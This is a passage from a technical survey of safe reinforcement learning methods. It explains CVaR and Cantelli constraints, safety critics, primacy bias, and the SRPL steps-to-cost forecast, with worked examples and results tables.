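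MASE completed training on a grid world and on Safety Gym without a single violation. This result depends on reliable margins of error and on the stop being available and safe. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot, and nobody can carry a Mars rover back to its starting point. The paper acknowledges that human intervention can be too expensive in hazardous places and leaves for future work agents that can return to the start on their own.

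### Limiting the worst fraction of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between an average and a ban. It is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction $\delta$ of episodes. Take a policy that produces the following costs in 100 episodes: 90 cost 10, six cost 50 and four cost 200. The mean is 20, which is under a limit of 25. The worst 5 percent consist of the four episodes at 200 and one at 50, so the CVaR at 5 percent is

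$$\frac{4 \times 200 + 50}{5} = 170$$

and the policy fails the same limit by a wide margin.

To make this a constraint, replace expected cost with CVaR and require $\text{CVaR}_\delta(\pi) \le \beta$. The agent does not have to sort its episodes, because CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(\pi) = \min_{\eta} \left( \eta + \frac{1}{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max(Z - \eta,\, 0)\right] \right)$$

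where $Z$ is the total cost of an episode. In the example the best choice is $\eta = 50$. Only the four worst episodes exceed it, each by 150, so the formula gives $50 + (0.04 \times 150)/0.05 = 170$ again. An algorithm can adjust $\eta$ along with the policy and handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier as usual.

A CVaR limit also caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit. If a policy's CVaR at the 5 percent level is at most 25, then at most 5 percent of its episodes have a cost above 25. Otherwise, all of the worst 5 percent would have costs above 25, and so their average, which is the CVaR, would also be above 25.

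But CVaR is still an average, taken over fewer episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,250 in one episode out of a thousand and nothing in the others has a CVaR of 25 at the 5 percent level. A limit of 25 on the mean would allow a cost of 25,000 at that frequency, so CVaR is a great improvement, but it does not exclude a rare disaster. It also does not closely approximate an almost-sure constraint in practice. When Sootla and colleagues used it this way, it failed on a task with a robot arm and left a significant number of episodes over the limit on other tasks.

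### A bound from the mean and the variance

A small fraction means little data. With 1,000 episodes and a fraction of 2 percent, a CVaR estimate relies on 20 episodes. A direct estimate of the violation probability $p$ relies on the violations alone, which become fewer as the agent gets safer. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, propose a method called Canary that learns from all the episodes with a cost. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost from the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ alone:

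$$P(Z > \beta) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\beta - \mu)^2} \quad \text{if } \mu < \beta$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ gives the constraint

$$\beta - \mu \;\ge\; \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta} - 1}$$

For a permitted violation probability of 2 percent, the inequality requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The margin is larger because the inequality must hold for every distribution, including the worst case.

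For each criterion, the table gives the lowest cost limit at which the policy with a CVaR of 170 would pass, if the designer accepts violations in 5 percent of episodes.

| Criterion | Lowest limit the policy meets |
|---|---|
| Actual probability of exceeding the limit | 50 |
| CVaR | 170 |
| Cantelli's inequality | 185 |
| Markov's inequality, from the mean alone | 400 |

The first three rows have the same order for every policy. Any policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test, and any policy that passes the CVaR test also meets the limit on the actual probability.

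Canary extends CPO to control the variance of the total cost as well. The square of the total cost can be written as an ordinary sum of costs if the agent keeps track of the cost so far, $y_t$. Without discounting, each new cost $c_t$ increases the square by $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$, so the same cost adds more to the square when the cost so far is higher.

Tangri and Calliess compared five methods on three tasks, with a permitted violation probability of 2 percent and 30 training runs for each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot moves to a target past hazards; and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table shows the violation probability over the second half of training, then the reward. CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit CVaR, and CPO here uses a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit.

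| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.0 |

Canary was the only method under 2 percent on all three tasks. Its reward was lower as a result, most clearly on EcoAnt, where it committed a tenth of the permitted violations and got less than half as much reward as CPO. On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO each met the target in 87 percent of runs. CVaR-CPO got more reward there, but rewards varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

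The policies on EcoAnt and PointGoal are safe because Cantelli's inequality is loose. In every run on those tasks, the policy settled slightly outside the Cantelli constraint but still had an acceptable violation probability on average. The method's theoretical bound on violations during training, inherited from CPO, doesn't explain this result, because the bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1 and the experiments use undiscounted costs.

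The more serious limitation is that Canary loses its advantage over CVaR when the only costs are rare failures. The relative variance of Canary's estimates is proportional to $1/(fN)$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $f$ is the fraction of them with any cost, while for CVaR it is proportional to $1/(\delta N)$. On EcoAnt every movement drains the battery, so $f$ is close to 1 and each episode provides information about the tail. If the only cost is a collision in one episode out of 10,000, $f$ is 0.0001 and almost no episodes provide that information. Tangri and Calliess state that the method needs frequent costs to be stable. It can extrapolate from many small costs to a rare large one, but it can't predict a collision from episodes that have no costs.

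Extrapolation is also risky when it assumes a particular shape for the tail. For the final EcoAnt policies, assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the violation probability by a factor of about two million.

### Learning the distribution of costs

A different approach is to learn the whole distribution of future costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains a network to predict quantiles of this distribution, such as the cost that only one episode in ten will exceed. Averaging the highest quantiles gives a CVaR estimate for each action. The policy maximises reward minus a multiplier times this estimate, and the multiplier rises whenever the CVaR of recent episodes is above the limit. An earlier method, WCSAC, adjusted its multiplier using the network's own estimate of risk. If that estimate was too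 low, the penalty was too low, so the new method adjusts its multiplier using observed costs instead. The "Langevin" part adds noise to the training of the reward estimates to make them more varied and robust.

With a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, counting one tie. On the task with a running ant robot, its reward was 3,104 and its cost 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. On PointGoal1, its reward was 11.0 and its cost 16.9, compared with 16.4 and 17.4 for TD3 with a PID-controlled multiplier. These costs are averages, so they are weak evidence for a method meant to improve the tail. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, every method tested stayed above the limit, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the traffic.

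They also prove that the error in estimated CVaR is at most the typical error in the quantiles divided by $\sqrt{\delta}$. This limit is about 3 times the typical quantile error for the worst tenth of episodes, and 100 times for the worst one in 10,000, where the network has seen the fewest examples.

### Comparing costs with a safe reference

*SteinGate* compares episode costs with a reference distribution instead of fitting the tail. The designer specifies this distribution, including how many episodes should have no cost and how many may reach the limit. After each batch, the algorithm measures how far the observed costs are from the reference and computes an upper bound on the risk. The next update improves reward if the bound is acceptable and otherwise only reduces cost, with no multiplier to trade one against the other.

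The experiments compare the method with CPO, Sauté RL, its variant Simmer (which changes the budget gradually during training), and EVO (Gao and colleagues' method, which models extreme costs). The table shows the share of episodes within a limit of 25 over the last fifth of training, then the average return of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% / 19.2 | 25.7% / 22.9 | 77.5% / 47.2 |
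| Sauté RL | 56.3% / 14.3 | 57.5% / 17.5 | 99.2% / 41.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8% / 12.3 | 69.8% / 15.6 | 91.5% / 40.8 |
| EVO | 98.8% / 3.7 | 99.7% / 3.2 | 99.0% / 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% / 9.8 | 99.8% / 12.7 | 99.2% / 46.2 |

EVO is too cautious on the two Goal tasks, where it is very safe but gets less than 40 percent of SteinGate's return. Sauté RL is safe with probability one in theory, but it keeps little more than half its episodes within the limit on those tasks. CPO does worst, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because a policy can meet a limit on the mean and still exceed it in many individual episodes.

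SteinGate succeeds at keeping episodes under the cost limit, which is different from preventing severe ones. Before comparing costs, the algorithm reduces every cost above the limit to the limit itself, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. The table doesn't distinguish them either. The method kept costs under control with as few as 8 episodes per batch, but a batch that small can miss rare failures, and a failure missing from the batch can't affect the comparison.

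### What a small limit on expected cost already guarantees

Defenders of expected cost can reply that a designer can cap the probability of failure without a new kind of constraint. By Boole's inequality, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ also limits the probability of any unsafe step to $\delta$. Work on real robots gives this reply some support. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) set out to extend their training method to chance constraints, but learning tended to stall when they used such a constraint directly, possibly because one yes-or-no signal per episode gives the agent too little to learn from. They trained their robots with an expected cumulative cost instead.

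They chose the cost so that meeting the cost constraint would guarantee the chance constraint. In an episode of 500 steps with a permitted failure probability of 0.05, each safe step has a cost of −0.0001 and each unsafe step a cost of 0.9999. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero is the same as requiring at most 0.05 expected unsafe steps. One unsafe step cancels the negative cost from 20 entirely safe episodes. In practice they also raised the cost of safe states near the boundary, which gives the agent a warning before it fails.

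Discounting weakens the guarantee, and Mestres and colleagues derive by how much. Over 500 steps, a discount factor of 0.9999 raises the bound on the failure probability only from 0.05 to 0.051. A factor of 0.99 raises it to about 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They found that some discounting worked better in training, so the best discount factor for training may not give the tightest bound.

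Their algorithm chooses the policy update closest to the one that would increase reward fastest, among those that meet a safety condition. When the cost is well below its limit, the condition hardly restricts the update. Near the limit, it blocks updates that would raise the cost too much, and above the limit, it requires updates that lower the cost. They used the algorithm to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. For walking, the constraints included keeping the robot's base at least 0.67 metres high and its body nearly upright. The policies were trained in simulation and ran on the real robots without further training.

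In simulation, the method had far fewer episodes with violations than ordinary PPO, with similar reward on the walking and drone tasks. On the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well there, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks.

The theorem would require at least 120,000 episodes for every policy update to keep the error in an estimated failure probability within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments used fewer episodes than the theorem requires and that their formal guarantees are much looser than the safety they observed.

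A limit on expected cost can therefore bound the probability of failure, and it may be easier to learn from than the probability itself. Using this limit sacrifices reward when unsafe steps come in long runs, as with the robot that gets caught for 50 steps at a time. The argument also applies only to whether a failure happens, not to how bad it is.

A smaller limit also does not make rare failures easier to detect. Most training batches will contain no rare failure to learn from, whether the limit applies to the expected number of unsafe steps or to the probability of failure.

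## The case for giving the agent a learned forecast of failure

All the constraints so far specify how much failure is acceptable, but not which states lead to it. In Safety Gym, the step just before a collision has a cost of 0, the same as a step in an empty corner of the room. The agent has to work out from occasional costs which of these states was dangerous.

Some researchers therefore train a separate network to predict future failure and give its predictions to the agent. Early methods used these predictions to block risky actions. Mani and colleagues' method, SRPL (Safety Representations for Policy Learning), instead feeds the prediction to the policy as an extra input and leaves every action available.

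### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a learned function that gives one number for the risk of future failure after taking a certain action in a certain state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one in *Learning to be Safe*, which introduced a method called SQRL. Failure ends the episode, and the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = C(s) + (1 - C(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

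where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. In an unsafe state the value is 1. In any other state it is the average value one step later, multiplied by the discount factor. The factor $1 - C(s)$ stops the sum at the first failure, so the value never exceeds 1.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and driving into a narrow aisle leads to a collision at the next step with probability 0.2 and otherwise never leads to a failure. The value of driving in is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. If the robot's policy always drives in from the entrance of the aisle, an action that brings the robot there has a value of $0.9 \times 0.18 = 0.162$. Earlier actions that lead to the aisle therefore also signal the risk of failure, but their values get smaller with each step back from the collision.

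SQRL uses the critic as a filter. The agent may only take actions whose predicted risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the policy would choose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their predicted risks are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes the first action and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

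The critic needs examples of failure to learn to predict it, so training has two phases. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task with the filter in place. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then trained to walk at 0.4. With the critic, it fell in about 5 percent of episodes while learning the faster gait, compared with about three times as many without it. The threshold also changed how much risk the agent took. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and between them at 0.2.

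Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk threshold if the critic is accurate and some other assumptions hold. One of these is that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above $\epsilon$. So at a threshold of 0.05, the proof doesn't cover an action that causes a crash once in 10,000 tries.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

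A critic that underestimates risk allows dangerous actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces CSC, a method that trains the critic to overestimate risk. CSC adds a term to the critic's training that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the stored data. These effects roughly cancel when the two sets of actions are alike, so predicted risk rises mainly when the policy chooses actions unlike those in the data.

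Before each step the agent draws an action from its policy and checks it against a threshold. If the action fails the check, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. The threshold depends on recent experience:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat{V}_C\right)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat{V}_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted probability of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass, so the agent takes the least risky action it has drawn.

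The guarantee builds on the one for CPO. Let $B$ be CPO's upper bound on expected cost, with $\chi$ as the limit. With high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

$$B + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\zeta$ is the error from estimating failures on a limited sample and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk. Overestimation lowers the bound, so it works as a safety margin.

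In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, CSC had up to 50 percent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. A stricter limit made the agent fail less but learn the task more slowly. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent whose only safety information is a failure signal has to fail a few times before it can learn to avoid failure.

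Researchers still use critics of this kind. One of the safety methods in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, hands control to a recovery policy when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The method trains two critics and uses the higher estimate.

### When the critic is too cautious

A critic can warn too often as well as too rarely. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but an agent without SQRL's filter learned to rotate it better.

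The choice of training data can make the filter too cautious. Suppose a robot collided in 60 percent of its trips through an aisle when it moved at random, and now collides in 2 percent. If half of the stored trips come from each period, the collision rate in the data is 31 percent. A filter with a threshold of 20 percent would keep the robot out of the aisle, and the robot would then collect no new data to correct the estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on recent episodes from the filtered policy, in which one careful action usually follows another.

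*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that deliberate overestimation can raise predicted costs almost everywhere, which shrinks the differences between actions that the policy needs in order to learn. If every direction looks equally dangerous, the robot can't learn from the critic which way to turn.

The *uncertain safety critic* adds most of the caution where its estimate is unreliable and the predicted cost is high. For each stored state and action, the algorithm estimates how much a small change in that sample would alter the critic. A large effect means that few other samples support the estimate. The weight on the cautious term grows with the logarithm of this uncertainty, and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, the algorithm also moves the estimates for the most uncertain samples towards those of similar samples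 with low uncertainty.

The table shows average reward, then average cost, on four of the six tasks in the comparison. DDPG is a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

| Task and cost limit | DDPG | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2, 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
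| CarButton2, 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic earns the most reward on the three car tasks, but it exceeds the cost limit on all four tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer safety violations, but their example of a reduction this large is relative to DDPG on CarButton1, where the uncertain critic's cost is slightly higher than the conservative critic's. The better evidence for their argument is that the uncertain critic gives the agent a clearer picture of where the hazards are. The policy uses the slope of the predicted cost map to find the safer direction, and on CarGoal2 the error in that slope was 0.10 for the uncertain critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one.

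### Primacy bias

Excessive caution was also the main reason for developing SRPL. Mani and colleagues trace this caution to *primacy bias*, an agent's tendency to give early experience too much weight in later learning. If the first few attempts at a task end in heavy penalties, the agent may learn to treat the whole area as dangerous and stop exploring before it finds the safe way through.

The term comes from Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who studied agents without safety constraints. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million more steps, the agent still hadn't recovered.

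In another experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, enough to cause a milder form of the same problem, and it performed poorly. They then gave all its stored experience to a new agent with fresh networks, which quickly learned to do well. So the data was good enough, but the old networks could no longer learn from it.

Another probable cause of excessive caution in safe reinforcement learning is that agents stop exploring after a few penalties, so they never collect the experience that would correct them. New networks trained on their data would also have little to learn from.

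### The Island Navigation experiment

Mani and colleagues illustrate this with Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into water ends the episode with a heavy penalty, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. To prevent the agent from memorising one route, they made four maps with different starting points, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent sees an image of the whole grid.

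They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict each action's return and usually takes the one with the highest predicted return. One version received only the image, and the other also received the distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

Without the distance, the predicted returns became low in every state, including safe ones. The agent went back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out at 100 steps. It had learned to avoid the water but seldom reached the goal. With the distance, the predictions were low next to the water and high three cells away from it. This agent explored much more of the island and learned an optimal policy.

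The image already shows every water cell, so the distance adds no information. The first agent had to work it out from pixels and a few penalties, and it stopped exploring before it succeeded. This is good evidence that the form of the information matters. But the researchers supplied the distance, and it was exact. An agent that has to learn its own forecast starts with a bad one, and it learns from the same early failures that caused the excessive caution.

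### Resetting the agent and tightening the limit

To counter primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the agent's networks, or the whole networks if these were small, to random values and kept the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of the SAC algorithm from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps.

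A temporary drop in performance does no harm in a simulator, but when an agent has to stay safe while it learns, each reset erases what it has learned about avoiding failure. When Mani and colleagues tried resets on DQN, the agent failed significantly more often during training and its performance did not improve much.

They also tested how caution depends on the cost limit by using CPO to train a simulated hand under several limits. The hand had 24 degrees of freedom and had to turn a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen had a cost of 1. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stopped moving.

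Mani and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to early penalties, but the limit may be enough to explain it. A limit of 0.01 allows about one drop in 100 episodes. Early in training, the hand will drop the pen far more often than that if it tries to turn it, so holding still may be the only policy that CPO can find that satisfies the constraint. CPO also discards old data after each update, so early penalties can affect later training only through their effect on the networks' weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

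A forecast could help an agent that misjudges which states are dangerous, but it helps much less if the agent judges the danger correctly and the limit is too strict to allow practice. In their main experiments on this task, Mani and colleagues raised the limit to 0.1 for agents with and without a forecast, because policies trained with a limit of zero had learned nothing.

### How SRPL works

At the centre of SRPL is the *steps-to-cost* (S2C) model, a neural network that takes the current state and predicts how many steps remain until the next unsafe one. Its output is a probability distribution over the numbers from 1 to $H_s$, the *safety horizon*. The final entry stands for remaining safe throughout the horizon. Training the model alongside the policy involves these steps:

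1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy.
2. The algorithm labels each state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the next unsafe one. The largest possible label is $H_s$, which every state receives if the episode had no failure.
3. It groups the labels into bins, so that the model has fewer probabilities to predict.
4. It stores the labelled states in a buffer that discards the oldest ones when full.
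5. It trains the S2C model on samples from the buffer.
6. It appends the model's output to the state, and the policy chooses its actions from this longer input.

If the agent sees through a camera, the last step appends the forecast to the features that another network extracts from the image.

Mani and colleagues used bins of four steps, with a horizon of 80 steps for the two Safety Gym tasks and 40 for the others. The forecast therefore adds 20 or 10 numbers to the agent's input.

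The training loss is the *cross-entropy*, which for a single state is

$$-\log p(\text{correct bin})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the bin containing the label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. When similar states have different labels, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probabilities match how often each bin occurs. If the robot has reached the mouth of the aisle 100 times and collided within four steps on 30 of them, the best prediction for the first bin is 0.3.

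Training the agent to predict the time to failure makes more use of each failure than training on the cost signal alone. A collision at step 40 of an episode puts a cost on only one state, but it gives a countdown label to each of the 40 states before it. These labels also come from what happened in the episode, whereas a safety critic like the one in SQRL learns partly from its own estimates for the next state, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

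Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from old policies makes a critic too pessimistic, but SRPL deliberately uses such data. The current policy visits only some of the states, and collecting enough fresh episodes to cover the rest would be slow and dangerous. However, a forecast based on the agent's entire history would describe policies it no longer follows. SRPL compromises by using a limited buffer, so the forecast reflects the agent's recent behavior as well as its current behavior.

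A forecast that is too pessimistic also does less direct harm in SRPL than in a filter. If the model predicts a 31 percent risk in an aisle where the robot now rarely collides, a filter may keep the robot out. In SRPL the robot can still drive through, and the policy can learn that this forecast usually precedes a good outcome.

However, the policy has to learn to use a forecast that keeps changing, because each update of the S2C model can change the policy's input for the same state. For algorithms such as CPO, which keep the policy fixed while they collect a batch of episodes, Mani and colleagues updated the S2C model more often than the policy. Off-policy algorithms such as CVPO change the policy at almost every step, and frequent updates to both networks made training unstable, so the researchers updated the S2C model much less often than the policy, at intervals 200 times as long as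 for CPO and similar algorithms.

SRPL can be added to almost any safe reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the agent's input. The agent still maximises expected return under the same limit on expected cost, and the same algorithm enforces that limit. The extra numbers are a function of the current state, so they can't improve the best possible policy, and any benefit has to come from making a good policy easier to learn. Sauté RL differs because it adds the remaining cost budget, which depends on past costs that the current state may not record.

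### Labelling an episode by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot runs an episode with seven states and hits a shelf in the last one. To keep the example small, let the safety horizon be 4 and each bin cover two steps.

| State | Steps to failure | Label | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 3–4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 6, collision | 0 | none | none |

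The collision state has no bin because the numbering starts at 1. If the collision ends the episode, the agent takes no further action and needs no forecast.

Now suppose the robot runs the same route again and misses the shelf. It doesn't fail, so every state gets the label 4. State 4 now appears in the data twice, once in the bin for steps 1–2 and once in the bin for steps 3–4. If these are the only two episodes, the best forecast for state 4 is 50 percent for each bin.

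State 2 has the label 4 in both episodes, although the robot crashed four steps later in one and never crashed in the other. The last bin therefore mixes failure at the horizon with no failure. Grouping makes this worse, because state 3, which was only three steps from the crash, also ends up in the last bin. In the pen task, with a horizon of 40 and bins of four, the last bin covers safe episodes and all failures at least 37 steps away. A high probability in that bin means that failure is unlikely in the next 36 steps, but the state may still be unsafe.

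Mani and colleagues chose a short horizon because they assumed that near-term danger matters most and that an agent can steer safely with that information. This is reasonable when the agent can still avoid a failure once it falls within the horizon. If a car needs 50 steps to stop and the horizon is shorter than that, the warning would come too late.

### What a distribution adds to a single number

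The S2C model's output is longer than a safety critic's, and the extra length is useful only if one number leaves out something the agent needs. For a failure that ends the episode, the recursion for the critic in SQRL works out to a simple formula. If failure comes after $T$ steps, the discounted cost is $\gamma^T$, and if it never comes, the cost is 0. The critic's value is therefore the average

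$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right]$$

This combines how likely a failure is with how soon it comes, and very different situations can have the same value. With a discount factor of 0.99, consider two states:

- In state A, the robot is certain to fail in exactly 69 steps if it follows its current policy. The value is $0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$.
- In state B, the robot fails at the next step with probability 0.505 and otherwise never fails. The value is $0.505 \times 0.99 \approx 0.50$.

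In state A the robot can carry on with its task for a while before it has to change course, but in state B it has to change course immediately. A filter based on the critic treats the two states alike, and so does a policy that receives only the critic's value.

With a horizon of 80 and bins of four steps, an accurate S2C model distinguishes the two states. For state A, it puts all the probability in the bin for steps 69–72. For state B, it puts 50.5 percent in the bin for steps 1–4 and the rest in the last bin. With a horizon of 40, the two forecasts still differ, but the forecast for state A has all the probability in the last bin, just like the forecast for a state with no danger. The critic does better here, because a value of 0.50 at least indicates that there is danger.

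A second critic with a discount factor of 0.9 can also separate the two states, since its value is about 0.0007 in state A and 0.45 in state B. With enough critics at different discount factors, the agent could in principle recover the whole distribution of $T$. The S2C model provides the same information in a form that a policy network can use directly.

The comparison also assumes that the agent's observations don't already show how much time is left before failure. If state A is a long corridor with a pit at the end, the robot's sensors may measure the distance to the pit, and the policy could combine that distance with the critic's value. The case for the distribution is strongest when the time to failure is hard to infer from the raw state, as with a walking robot that is slowly losing its balance.

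Mani and colleagues argue that a single number cannot represent the uncertainty in the environment and in the agent's later choices. In an ablation, they tried a single number as the extra input, and it worked less well.

### Feasibility scores

A single number can still help if the agent learns from it in a different way. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to summarise the state in a way that makes future danger easy to predict. The policy receives this summary, called an *embedding*, along with the raw state. The quantity that the network learns to predict is the *feasibility score*:

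$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t \, \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the cost $t$ steps later. When every cost is 0 or 1, the largest term comes from the first unsafe step, so the score is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ again. It therefore can't distinguish states A and B either.

The feasibility score has an advantage over the usual cost prediction when an episode continues after a failure. Suppose a robot is about to spend 50 steps in a hazard, with a cost of 1 at each step, and will then be safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of its future costs is 39.5 at the first unsafe step and falls to 1 at the last. The feasibility score stays at 1 throughout. Cen and colleagues prove that along any path, the score's average change from step to step is no larger than the discounted sum's. A smoother quantity should be easier for a network to learn from rare costs.

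The network also learns to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action, so that the embeddings reflect how the environment changes. The policy still trains under an ordinary limit on expected cost, using a Lagrange multiplier.

With a cost limit of 10, the full method had an average reward of 12.7 on PointGoal2 and 10.7 on PointButton1. Without the feasibility score, the rewards fell to 7.1 and 9.0. The average cost was close to 10 in all four cases, as we should expect from a Lagrangian method, which uses any spare allowance to earn more reward. The better representation helped the agent earn more reward at the same cost, but it did not make the final policy safer.

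The benefit was greater under tight limits. An agent with a looser limit has less need to know exactly where the danger is. When the limit was above 30 on the tasks Cen and colleagues tested, their method performed about as well as one that learned to predict the ordinary sum of costs.

Later work has kept this division between what the agent learns and what the designer requires. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses information about the feasibility of individual states during training, but counts a policy as safe in evaluation if its average cost per episode is within the limit. In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), agents learn to predict survival from a single bit that signals failure. On 12 simulated tasks, they survived longer and spent more time at their goals than agents trained without the failure signal.

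A forecast of the first failure does not depend on what happens afterwards. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same limitation in agents that predict when they will first reach a goal, and such an agent may rush through the goal without stopping. If two robots will enter a hazard at the same moment, they have the same time to failure, even if one will leave after one step and the other will stay for 50.

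### Counting the actions that avoid failure

The time to failure also depends on how well the agent acts. A skilled driver can follow a cliff road for hours where a beginner may last a minute. Mani and colleagues describe their representation as centred on the state, arguing that some situations, such as driving in the wrong lane, are dangerous under any policy. But the labels come from what the agent did, so the forecast for the cliff road would change as the driver improved.

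In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) proposed a signal that depends only on the environment. It measures how many of the actions available in a state allow the agent to avoid failure forever. Their example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity is stronger at lower heights. At each height, the ship can fall freely or use one of two thrust settings. At the lowest height from which it can still avoid a crash, only one action works, so the measure is 1. One level below that, the ship has not crashed yet but no action can save it, so the measure is 0.

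If the ship has hovered successfully at the lowest safe height in recent episodes, an S2C model would forecast no failure there. Heim and colleagues' measure would still be 1, indicating that any other action is fatal. That information could help an agent that is still exploring and sometimes acts at random.

The measure is also harder to learn than the S2C model, because the agent has to find out what would happen after actions it normally avoids, while the S2C model needs only the episodes the agent has already run. Heim and colleagues also assume that each action has one fixed outcome, but a robot among moving people can take the same action and get different outcomes. They could reduce failures by using an estimate of the measure during learning, but they could guarantee safety only once the agent had learned it.

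## What the experiments with time-to-failure input found

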